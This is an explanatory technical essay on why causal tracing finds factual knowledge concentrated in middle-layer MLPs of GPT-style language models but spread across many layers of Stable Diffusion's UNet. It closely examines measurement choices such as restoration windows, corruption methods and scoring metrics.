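# Why knowledge localises in language models but disperses in diffusion denoisers

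## How the two kinds of model work, and what causal tracing measures

Knowledge localisation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers try to find which internal parts of a network are responsible for a particular piece of content in its output, such as the name of a city in a sentence or the style of a painter in a picture. A common tool is causal tracing, in which the experimenter corrupts part of the input, restores selected internal values from an uncorrupted run, and measures how much of the original output returns.

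*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied causal tracing to GPT-style language models and found that the effects for facts were concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and found that the effects for visual content were spread across many layers of its denoising network.

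### Predicting the next token

GPT is an autoregressive language model. It takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. Their prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" contains the subject (the Space Needle) and the relation (the city something stands in), and the model has to supply the correct object, "Seattle".

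Treat each word of this prompt as one token, which gives six positions. For each position $i$ the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its place in the text. Each layer $l$ then adds two more vectors:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from the layer's attention part and $m$ from its feed-forward part, the MLP. GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

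Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and an addition stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. In an experiment, replacing the hidden state $h_i^{(20)}$ therefore replaces the contributions of twenty layers at once, whereas replacing $m_i^{(20)}$ replaces only one term of the sum.

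Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention layer computes weights over the positions available to it and adds in a weighted mixture of the information they hold. The MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform the information at "Needle" but cannot move it to "downtown". It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

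GPT's attention also has a causal mask, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "Space", the model has no access to "Needle". At "Needle", the last subject token, it has access to the whole name for the first time, but not yet to the words "is in downtown". So when the model works out anything about the building at that position, it has no information about which of the building's properties the rest of the sentence will require.

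The prediction comes from the top layer at the final position, "downtown". MLPs process each position separately, so information about the Space Needle can reach the final position only through attention in some layer.

### Removing noise from an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the approach the form that most later image generators took over. Training begins with a real image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise to it, a little at each of $T$ steps. *FreeU* (2023) writes one such step as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}$ and variance $\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is small. Many small draws of this kind add up to one large one, so the noisy image at step $t$ also has a direct formula:

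$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ up to step $t$. It falls from near 1, where the image is almost clean, towards 0, where only the noise $\epsilon$ remains.

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and it predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error

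$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

Predicting the noise also predicts the image, because one can solve the formula for $x_0$. That estimate is poor when $x_t$ is mostly noise, so the sampler moves only part of the way towards it, feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network, and repeats. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) gives 25 to 1,000 steps as a typical range. Generating one image therefore takes many passes through the same network, with the same weights each time, whereas GPT computes its probability for "Seattle" in a single pass.

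Stable Diffusion is based on a system designed by Rombach and colleagues, whose main change was to move denoising out of pixel space. An autoencoder first compresses the image to a smaller grid of vectors, the latent $z$. With a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. Noising and denoising both happen entirely on this grid, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels in one pass.

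**The text encoder.** A separate network encodes the caption. In Stable Diffusion this is the text half of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a common space. The developers' model card, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes it as fixed and pretrained, so the denoiser had to learn to use the encodings CLIP provided. Basu and colleagues describe it as a stack of 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, and with a causal mask like GPT's, although it was not trained to predict the next word. It outputs a sequence of vectors, one per token of the caption, which stays the same throughout denoising.

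The denoiser is a UNet, a type of network that *U-Net* (2015) introduced for segmenting biomedical images. Its first half repeatedly halves the resolution of the grid while doubling the number of values stored at each point. Its second half enlarges the grid again in steps. After each step, the network takes the feature map of the same size from the first half and places it alongside the current one. These links, called skip connections, let fine detail reach the second half without passing through the coarse middle.

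Stable Diffusion's version has down-blocks, a mid-block and up-blocks, and Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in it, of three types. Residual layers (also called ResNet layers) use convolutions, which combine neighbouring points of the grid. Self-attention layers let any point of the grid draw on any other. Cross-attention layers bring in the caption, by the formula

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

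where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at that depth and $d$ for the length of the vectors compared. Each point of the grid supplies a query, a row of $Q$. Each caption token supplies a key and a value, a row of $K$ and a row of $V$. The softmax turns the match between a query and the keys into weights that add up to 1, and the point receives the values mixed in those proportions. A point where a dog is taking shape can in this way draw mainly on the token "dog".

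Each cross-attention layer has its own three matrices, but all the layers take in the same encoded caption. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), these layers sit at three levels of resolution. The caption therefore enters the UNet at many depths within one pass, and again at every step, whereas in GPT the prompt enters once, at the bottom of the stack.

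**Guidance.** Left to its plain conditional prediction, a diffusion model may follow the caption only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replace the condition at random with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

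$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Raising $w$ pushes the result further in the direction in which the caption changes the prediction, which improves the match with the caption and reduces variety. (Notation differs between authors. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) uses a scale equal to $1+w$, so its value for the ordinary conditional prediction is 1, and 0 means that the caption has no influence.)

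Guidance also changes how much an intervention inside the network affects the combined prediction. If the intervention shifts only the conditional prediction by $\delta$, the combined prediction shifts by $(1+w)\delta$. If it shifts both predictions by $\delta$, the combined prediction shifts by only $\delta$, because the $w\delta$ terms cancel.

### The three runs of causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. In a neural network, the intermediate variables are activations, the values the network computes between input and output. Meng and colleagues compare three runs.

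The clean run uses the normal prompt, and the experimenter records every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so a place name still fits as the next word, but the noise badly damages the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one chosen position and layer with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

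Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the right object in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h}(o)$ for its probability after restoring activation $h$. The total effect of the corruption is $P(o) - P_*(o)$. The indirect effect of the activation is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

and its mean over many prompts is the average indirect effect, or AIE.

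Raw differences are hard to compare between models, because the same kind of noise may cost one model most of its confidence and another model very little. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, therefore divide by the damage done:

$$\text{normalised IE}(h) = 100 \times \frac{P_{*,\,h}(o) - P_*(o)}{P(o) - P_*(o)}$$

A normalised effect of 0% means no recovery and 100% means full recovery. If "Seattle" has probability 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after a restoration, the indirect effect is 0.40 and the normalised effect is 50%. For a fact with a lower clean probability, where the three values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, the indirect effect is only 0.10 but the normalised effect is still 50%. When the noise barely lowers the probability of the correct answer, the denominator is close to zero and the normalised score becomes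 erratic.

One MLP or attention layer adds little to the residual stream, so restoring it alone may have almost no effect. Park and Jo, like Meng and colleagues before them, restore several adjacent MLP or attention layers together. The wider this window, the less precisely a peak in the results identifies a single layer.

The indirect effect tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the content back, given the damage elsewhere. It does not test whether the activation is necessary, meaning that the content disappears without it. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. If either of two layers can deliver "Seattle" by itself, restoring either one gives a large effect, but removing one from an undamaged model changes nothing because the other still delivers the answer. If the model needs both layers together, restoring one at a time gives no effect,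 even though removing either would destroy the answer.

Indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because neighbouring hidden states in the residual stream hold much of the same information and each can score highly for carrying it. Researchers call content localised when a few components account for most of the measured effect, and distributed when many components each show some of it. Either description holds only for a particular method and choice of component.

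Causal tracing has to change in two ways for an image generator. An image has no correct token whose probability researchers could measure, so Basu and colleagues use the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how similar an image is to a caption. A UNet layer also runs once per denoising step, so they restore the layer's clean output at every step, whereas a restoration in GPT inserts a value at one token position in a single pass.

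### Two senses of "knowledge"

Tracing also targets different knowledge in the two kinds of model. In the work on GPT, knowledge is a fact with one right answer, which the prompt leaves out. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the word "Seattle", so the model has to supply the link between building and city from its training. On their project page, Meng and colleagues also require that knowledge carry over to other contexts, which distinguishes it from words uttered by rote. A model that completes this sentence but fails on a paraphrase has only memorised a string of words.

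Basu and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean visual attributes, chiefly objects, styles, colours and actions. Their captions follow templates such as "A photo of <object> in <location>" or "A <object> in the style of <artistic-style>". The prompt already names what should appear, and the model has to supply its appearance, such as the brushwork and colours that go with the words "van gogh". Many different pictures can match the same caption, and some match it better than others.

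Some captions require something closer to factual knowledge. "The President of the US" names an office, so the generator has to supply a particular person's face, which can be right or wrong. Basu and colleagues use such captions when they edit the model, but their tracing uses the four attributes.

### Stored in weights, or passing through activations

Where a model keeps its knowledge can mean where in its weights or where in its activations. Weights are numbers set during training that then stay fixed for every prompt, while activations are computed anew each time the model runs. If a model can answer questions about the Space Needle at any time, something in its weights must make that possible. Causal tracing, however, intervenes on activations. A high indirect effect at some layer shows that the content was present there, in a usable form, while the model processed that prompt. The layer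 may have produced the content from its own weights or passed it on from earlier layers.

The ambiguity is larger in a diffusion model. By the middle of a clean run, the latent already contains a partly formed image, and every UNet layer computes its activations from that latent. A residual layer with no direct access to the caption will carry traces of Van Gogh's style because that image has them. Copying the layer's activations into a corrupted run can restore the style even if its weights contain nothing specific to Van Gogh.

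To test whether a fact is stored where tracing shows it passing, researchers also need an experiment that changes the weights. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that maps a key $k$, which represents the subject, to a value $v$, which holds what the model has learned about it, so that $Wk \approx v$. If this is right, editing $W$ alone should make the model give Paris as the Space Needle's location, even in paraphrases, without changing its answers about other buildings. Even a successful edit leaves some doubt about where the original fact was stored, because the edit may create the new association in a layer that never held the old one. Park and Jo therefore treat where a fact is traced and where it is best edited as separate questions, and measure each directly.

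## The causal tracing experiments that showed the contrast

The contrast between the two kinds of model comes from three papers published between 2022 and 2024, all on models that have since been replaced. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Basu and colleagues traced visual attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) extended their method to newer image generators, where the results changed again.

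### The peak in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, their own dataset of factual statements, using only facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. A fact qualified if the correct object appeared in the model's continuation before any other capitalised word. The model gave the correct next token a mean probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject tokens, with ten noise samples per prompt, reduced this to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

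Meng and colleagues then restored one hidden state at a time, for every combination of token position and layer. Two areas of the resulting grid had strong effects. One was the final token in the last layers, which they expected because restoring the top state at that position restores the prediction completely. The other, which was a new finding, was the last subject token in the middle layers.

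To find out which part of a layer was responsible, the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so they restored each type of output across ten adjacent layers, from four below the chosen layer to five above it.

| What they restored | Token position | Layer at the peak (0 to 47) | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
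| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Final token | 32 | about 8.0 points | 43% |

(The height of the first peak is uncertain. The main text gives 8.7 points, but the appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

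At the last subject token, the MLPs have about four times the effect of attention, whose effect peaks later, at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs at the subject token process information or only pass it along. Restoring a hidden state in a low layer gives the MLPs above it at the same position cleaner input, so they produce cleaner output. The researchers blocked this by freezing those MLPs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. A clean state in a low layer therefore has little effect unless the middle-layer MLPs process it.

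From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add remembered properties to the residual stream at the last subject token, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the final position. They also conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, meaning any one of them could store any fact. "Localised" therefore means in one type of component, at one token position, and in a band of layers rather than a single layer. The experiments used a window of ten layers out of 48, so they could not have traced a fact to a single layer.

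The best location also varies somewhat between prompts. When the best window of MLPs was chosen separately for each prompt, it raised the probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Part of that gap is a selection effect, since the maximum of many noisy values tends to be high, but part of it is real. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive MLP outputs were at "Windows", the first word of the name. In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" made no difference.

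The overall pattern held in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the peak moved to different layers, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX showed more attention effect in the first layers. It also held under most changes to the noise. Corrupting the token after the subject as well weakened the effects but left them in the same place. Noise of one standard deviation instead of three did too little damage for the method to work. Later studies have raised doubts about how sharp the peak is, but Basu and colleagues had this result in mind when they turned to images.

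### The spread in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues wrote 1,344 captions from templates: 168 for objects, 560 for styles, 560 for colours and 56 for actions. They also tried viewpoints and numbers of objects, but excluded them because Stable Diffusion often gets them wrong even without added noise. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the embedding of the words that name the attribute, such as "van gogh". They then restored one UNet layer from the clean run at every denoising step, in both of the predictions that guidance combines, and let the model finish the image.

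Their appendix lists all 70 layers by name, which makes it possible to count them by type.

| Layer type | Down-blocks | Mid-block | Up-blocks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Cross-attention | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Feed-forward | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Residual | 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

Basu and colleagues measure success by the CLIP score between the finished image and the original caption. They define the indirect effect as the absolute difference between the restored and the corrupted image's scores, but they drop the corrupted score because it is the same for every layer. The restored score alone is enough to rank layers on one caption, but it does not show how much of the damage a layer repairs, and they report no total effect to compare with the 18.6 points in GPT-2 XL. CLIP scores also vary within a narrow range. When they later removed 50 artists'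 styles from the model, the score against the artists' names fell only from 0.29 to 0.21.

Basu and colleagues used human ratings to set the CLIP score threshold for each attribute. For ten prompts per attribute, people marked whether the images from each restoration were faithful to the caption. The researchers kept the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged the CLIP score for each, and took the lowest average as the threshold. They then applied it to the full set of captions and called every layer that scored above it causal.

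This threshold classifies each layer as causal or not, and it is set at the score of the weakest layer that the raters still accepted. Meng and colleagues used no threshold and described a peak by its height. A UNet in which one layer scored far higher than the rest could still have many layers classified as causal under the threshold. The diffusion paper shows the scores as bars of varying intensity, but it does not state how many layers passed for each attribute.

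Basu and colleagues found causal layers throughout the UNet, most densely in the up-blocks, and the set of causal layers differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. The layers that restored objects included a residual layer in the second down-block, and those that restored colours included a feed-forward layer in the same block.

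The researchers were most surprised by the cross-attention layers. The caption enters through these layers, yet restoring one of them usually failed to recover the image. For example, the main object was still missing after they restored the first cross-attention layer. They concluded that cross-attention layers are not causally important and that much of the knowledge lies in the residual and self-attention layers. The one exception in their results was the mid-block's cross-attention layer, which was causal for actions, such as a dog running.

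The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. When the clean output of one cross-attention layer is restored, the other 15 still receive the damaged caption, so the failure shows only that a single such layer is rarely sufficient. It does not show whether several together would be sufficient, or whether they are necessary. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* later used prompt swapping, which tests several cross-attention layers at once.

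### What the experimenter copies

Basu and colleagues write only that they restore a layer's "activations", which could mean either the layer's own contribution or the whole stream at that point. But their layer names match those in diffusers, a widely used library for diffusion models, and its code shows what each type of layer outputs.

In a copy of that code on Hugging Face, the self-attention module returns its own output, and the surrounding block adds this to the running features afterwards. An adapted version, also on Hugging Face, has the same arrangement for cross-attention. Residual layers work differently. In the copy that the software toolbox MMagic publishes, the addition takes place inside the layer:

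$$\text{output} = \frac{\text{input} + \text{new contribution}}{\text{scale factor}}$$

If Basu and colleagues copied each module's output, which is the natural reading, restoring an attention layer puts back only what that layer adds. Restoring a residual layer puts back the entire main stream at that depth, including everything earlier layers contributed, so only the features that reach later layers through skip connections stay corrupted.

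That makes the comparison between layer types uneven. Even if cross-attention supplied all the content, a later residual layer could score higher than any single cross-attention layer, because its output would include what several of them had added. A residual layer near the end of the UNet has a further advantage because little processing follows it, so restoring it at every step reproduces most of the clean prediction. Twelve of the 22 residual layers are in the up-blocks, where Basu and colleagues found causal layers to be densest.

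The same procedure would make knowledge in GPT-2 XL look equally distributed across all 48 layers. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state at one token position, whereas the UNet experiment restores a layer at every point of the grid. Restoring the hidden states at all token positions of any GPT layer would reproduce the model's clean prediction exactly, because the later layers compute everything from those states.

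Still, the residual layers do not explain the whole spread. The layers named above for style, colour and action are attention and feed-forward layers, so the experimenter restored only each layer's own contribution, and that was enough to bring the attribute back. Restoring a single contribution in GPT-2 XL did almost nothing. However, the UNet restoration covers the whole grid at every denoising step, which makes it a much larger intervention than replacing one vector in one pass of GPT-2 XL.

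Restoring the first self-attention layer's clean activations can bring back the style, but the layer cannot have retrieved that style from the words "van gogh". It comes before any cross-attention layer, so within a single pass it has had no access to the caption. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, the layer's activations are identical in both at the first denoising step, and restoring them changes nothing. At later steps the activations differ only because the latents have drifted apart as the clean run turns into a Van Gogh. The copied activations therefore carry information about a partly formed picture.

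Another experiment by Basu and colleagues points the same way. They restored the residual layer that was causal for objects and, in all the cross-attention layers after it, replaced the encoding of the whole caption with noise. That cut off at least 12 of the 16 cross-attention layers from the text. In the example images, the right objects appeared anyway. Basu and colleagues describe the activations of such layers as signatures of visual attributes, which can make the caption unnecessary once they are in place. That fits an activation that already contains much of the clean image. It is weaker evidence that the layer's weights store what a vase looks like. (They show pictures for this test and no scores.)

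### A single state in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues also traced the 24 layers of CLIP's text encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that most resembles GPT. They corrupted the attribute's embedding as before and restored one layer at one token. Only one restoration worked for all four attributes: the first self-attention layer, at the last subject token. They found the same state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, although the evidence there consists of example images. (They used the finding to build an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, that changes this layer's weights.)

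So one system contains a text network with a single causal state and an image network with many. The text network's state is at the last subject token, like the peak in GPT, but it is in the first attention layer.

A simple explanation for why the effect vanishes after the first layer is that information about the subject spreads to later tokens. The UNet reads the encoder's output at every token position, including those after the subject. From the second self-attention layer onwards, these later tokens draw on the subject token's updated state. If the experimenter repairs the subject token in the first layer, the later tokens can still pick up the correct information. By the fifth layer, they have picked up damaged information several times, and repairing the subject token no longer corrects all of it.

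This fits the example images for the fifth and sixth self-attention layers, where restoration fails, but not the first MLP. An MLP processes each position separately, so no information can leave the subject token between the first self-attention layer and the MLP directly after it. If timing were all that mattered, restoring that MLP should work about as well as restoring the attention layer. But Basu and colleagues report that the attention layer is the only causal state.

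The difference may come from what each restoration repairs. The layer names refer to attention and MLP modules, which suggests that the experiment again restored the output of single modules. The first attention layer's clean output mixes information from the undamaged embeddings of every word up to and including the subject, and the first MLP then processes the sum of this output and the noisy embedding. Restoring the MLP's output instead leaves both the noisy embedding and the corrupted attention output in the residual stream. Restoring the full hidden state at the subject token after each block could separate the two accounts. If information moves on to later tokens, the effect should decline gradually with depth. Basu and colleagues do not report such a test.

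This state's position also makes the finding different from the one in GPT-2 XL. The first self-attention layer reads the newly noised embeddings directly, so restoring it partly undoes the noise. The peak in GPT-2 XL is about 15 layers higher, and the freezing experiment shows that MLP computation along the way is necessary. A single causal state in the encoder is therefore poor evidence that the encoder stores what Van Gogh's paintings look like, because it may only show where the encoder first combines the tokens of his name.

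### Newer generators

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* applied the same kind of tracing to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and again found causal layers throughout the UNet. In DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly instead of a compressed latent, no layer had a strong effect. The single causal state in the text encoder was absent from both DeepFloyd and SD-XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The paper concludes that causal tracing fails to pinpoint knowledge in these two models.

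Tracing one layer at a time can give a flat result like DeepFloyd's even when layers matter, because the content may depend on many layers together and no single one can restore it. The MLPs in GPT-2 XL would have looked unimportant if Meng and colleagues had restored them only one at a time. DeepFloyd's flat result may likewise reflect the number of layers restored at once more than the network itself.

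The text encoders also changed, which could remove the single state even if the UNet works the same way. SD-XL has two CLIP encoders, so restoring a state in one leaves the other corrupted. DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model whose encoder has no causal mask. Every token, including those before the subject, can therefore attend to the corrupted subject from the first layer on, and the last subject token loses its special position. Both explanations are conjectures that fit the designs, and no experiment here tests them directly.

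The variation among these generators matters more than any one result for explaining the spread. All of them use UNets, denoise in many steps and take in the caption through attention layers, yet the results range from causal layers in many places to none. These shared features may make a GPT-like peak less likely, but they do not determine what tracing will find.

### Everything that differs, and five explanations

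Basu and colleagues call their procedure "somewhat analogous" to that of Meng and colleagues. The table sets out how far the analogy goes.

| | GPT-2 XL | Stable Diffusion's UNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 48 transformer layers in one stack | 70 layers at several resolutions, with skip connections |
| Entry of the prompt | Once, below the first layer | Through 16 cross-attention layers, at every step |
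| Passes per output | One | Many, each starting from the latest latent |
| Content traced | A fact that the prompt leaves out | An attribute that the prompt names |
| Output | One token | An image |
| Test prompts | 1,000 facts the model knows | 1,344 captions from templates |
| Corruption | Noise on the subject's embeddings | Noise on the embeddings of the attribute's name |
| Extent of a restoration | One token position, one pass | The whole grid, every step |
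| Unit | One hidden state, or ten adjacent MLP or attention outputs | One layer |
| What the restored values contain | The whole stream (hidden state) or single contributions (MLP, attention) | The whole main stream (residual layers) or one contribution (other layers) |
| Score | Probability of the correct token | CLIP score |
| Verdict | Height of a peak | Pass or fail against a threshold from human ratings |

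The two experiments differ in all of these ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Five explanations cover most of the differences in the table, and more than one may be true. Telling them apart requires models that differ in only one factor.

GPT has to carry whatever it recalls about the subject through one stack of layers to the end, whereas the UNet can draw on the caption again at 16 depths and at every denoising step. If this difference causes the contrast, an image denoiser that received its caption only at the input should show a compact group of causal layers, even if it kept the UNet and the many steps. A language model that read its prompt through cross-attention at every depth should also lose its peak in causal effect.

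The cause could also be the denoiser's architecture. Skip connections carry features around the middle of a UNet, so no single layer there handles everything, and layers at different resolutions may specialise in different aspects of the picture. A diffusion transformer (DiT) instead denoises images with a plain stack of transformer blocks. If this explanation is right, replacing the UNet with a DiT should produce a band like GPT's, even though the model still generates images in steps.

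Iterative denoising is a third possible explanation. Each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input, so content that one layer adds at an early step is available to every layer at later steps. The first self-attention layer's effect on style looks like an example. The best test is a masked diffusion language model, which starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. If this explanation is right, that model should show scattered effects for the same facts that GPT retrieves in a band of layers, while an image generator that needs only one step should show concentrated effects.

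Knowledge may instead spread across layers in diffusion models because their output is an image. "Seattle" is one choice among tokens, while a painter's style shows in brushwork, colour and composition all over the canvas, and different layers could supply different parts of it. If this explanation is right, the same spread should appear in autoregressive image models, which share GPT's architecture and produce a picture token by token, without denoising.

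Finally, differences in measurement may create much of the contrast. The experimenters restored different amounts of the network, scored the results on different scales and used different criteria for what counted as causal. If these differences are the cause, tracing both models with the same kind of unit and the same criterion should bring the results closer together. Changing the procedure should also change the result for a single model. Restoring whole layers at all positions should make GPT-2 XL look distributed, and restoring only the contributions of individual layers, at a few steps or in a small part of the image, should make a UNet look more concentrated.

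## How concentrated factual recall is in language models

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, while Basu and colleagues restored one UNet layer at a time. This difference in method could account for much of the apparent contrast between the two kinds of model. Later studies of language models have varied the number of layers restored at once and other parts of the tracing procedure, and some have used different methods to count the layers a model needs for a single fact.

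### How a window enlarges small contributions

A made-up example shows what a restoration window can do. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the probability of the correct answer depends on its logit $x$ through the sigmoid function,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

and that $x = -5$ in the corrupted run. Ten layers each add 1 to the logit when the experimenter restores them, whatever the other layers do.

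| Layers restored | Logit | Probability | Rise over the corrupted run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 | – |
| 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

Every layer adds the same amount to the logit, but restoring five layers raises the probability about 44 times as much as restoring one. The sigmoid is nearly flat at −5 and steepest at 0, so restoring a single layer barely changes the probability. Restoring the ten layers one at a time and adding up the increases in probability gives 0.113, while restoring them together gives 0.987. In logits, both totals would be 10.

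Now suppose the ten contributing layers are layers 12 to 21 of a 48-layer model. As Meng and colleagues did, the experimenter slides a ten-layer window along the model, covering from four layers below the chosen layer to five above. At layer 16 the window covers all ten contributing layers, and the probability reaches 0.993. At layers 11 and 21 it covers five, and the probability is 0.5. At layer 8 it covers two, and the probability is 0.047. The plot has one broad peak centred on layer 16, although layer 16 contributes no more than its neighbours.

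A model in which layer 16 alone added all 10 points would produce a similar plot, because every window that included layer 16 would reach 0.993. Its edges would be sharper, but averaging over many prompts would blur them if the decisive layer varied a little from fact to fact. Restoring one layer at a time distinguishes the two models, because this one would show a single effect of 0.987 at layer 16, while the other would show ten effects of 0.011 each.

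The peak in GPT-2 XL is good evidence that the contributing layers are close together. If the ten layers were spread evenly through the model, one in every five, no window of ten could cover more than two of them, and the probability would never rise above 0.047. However, the peak doesn't show how much any one of these layers contributes. Overlapping windows can also produce misleading peaks, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes a peak in a masked diffusion language model to this overlap.

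A windowed trace of GPT is therefore not directly comparable to a single-layer trace of a UNet. On the same hypothetical model, a windowed trace would produce a tall peak, while a single-layer trace would produce ten barely visible effects.

### Changing the corruption, the score and the window

GPT-2 XL is less extreme than the made-up model. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, where they repeated the original experiment with different settings. (Activation patching is another name for causal tracing.) They compared corrupting the prompt with the noise that Meng and colleagues had used and replacing the subject with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "Kinkakuji Temple" in a prompt about which city it stands in. For the replacements, they built 145 pairs of prompts, matched in length, and used each prompt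 in a pair both as the clean one and as the corrupted one.

With noise and a window of five MLP layers, a clear peak appeared around layer 16 at the last subject token, but it was hardly noticeable when subjects were replaced instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, which may disrupt more of its computation than the experimenter intends. Their evidence comes from another task and a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copy the right name to the end. In clean runs, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they split their attention between the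 two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the copying recovered all of the lost score after a replacement but only about half after noise.

This does not show that the noise peak is an artifact, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it does. Replacement is also biased. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks, so the corrupted run keeps what they have in common, and restoring a layer can only bring back what distinguishes them. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

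The choice of score also matters. The researchers used both the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Kyoto". For each score, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the corresponding figure for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
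| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The last subject token stands out much more when the score is a probability. With noise corruption and logit difference as the score, it has less effect than the middle tokens. The sigmoid is a likely reason, since at low probabilities it enlarges big contributions more than small ones, which exaggerates the position with the largest effect. It also hides layers that lower the right answer's logit. In the made-up model, a layer that lowered the logit from −5 to −6 would change the probability only from 0.007 to 0.002. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly for this reason.

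They also tested the window by restoring each MLP layer alone and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, joint restoration peaked at 1.40 times this sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten, compared with almost 9 times in the made-up model. So the window inflates the peak in GPT-2 XL, but the summed single-layer effects still account for between 57% and 71% of its height.

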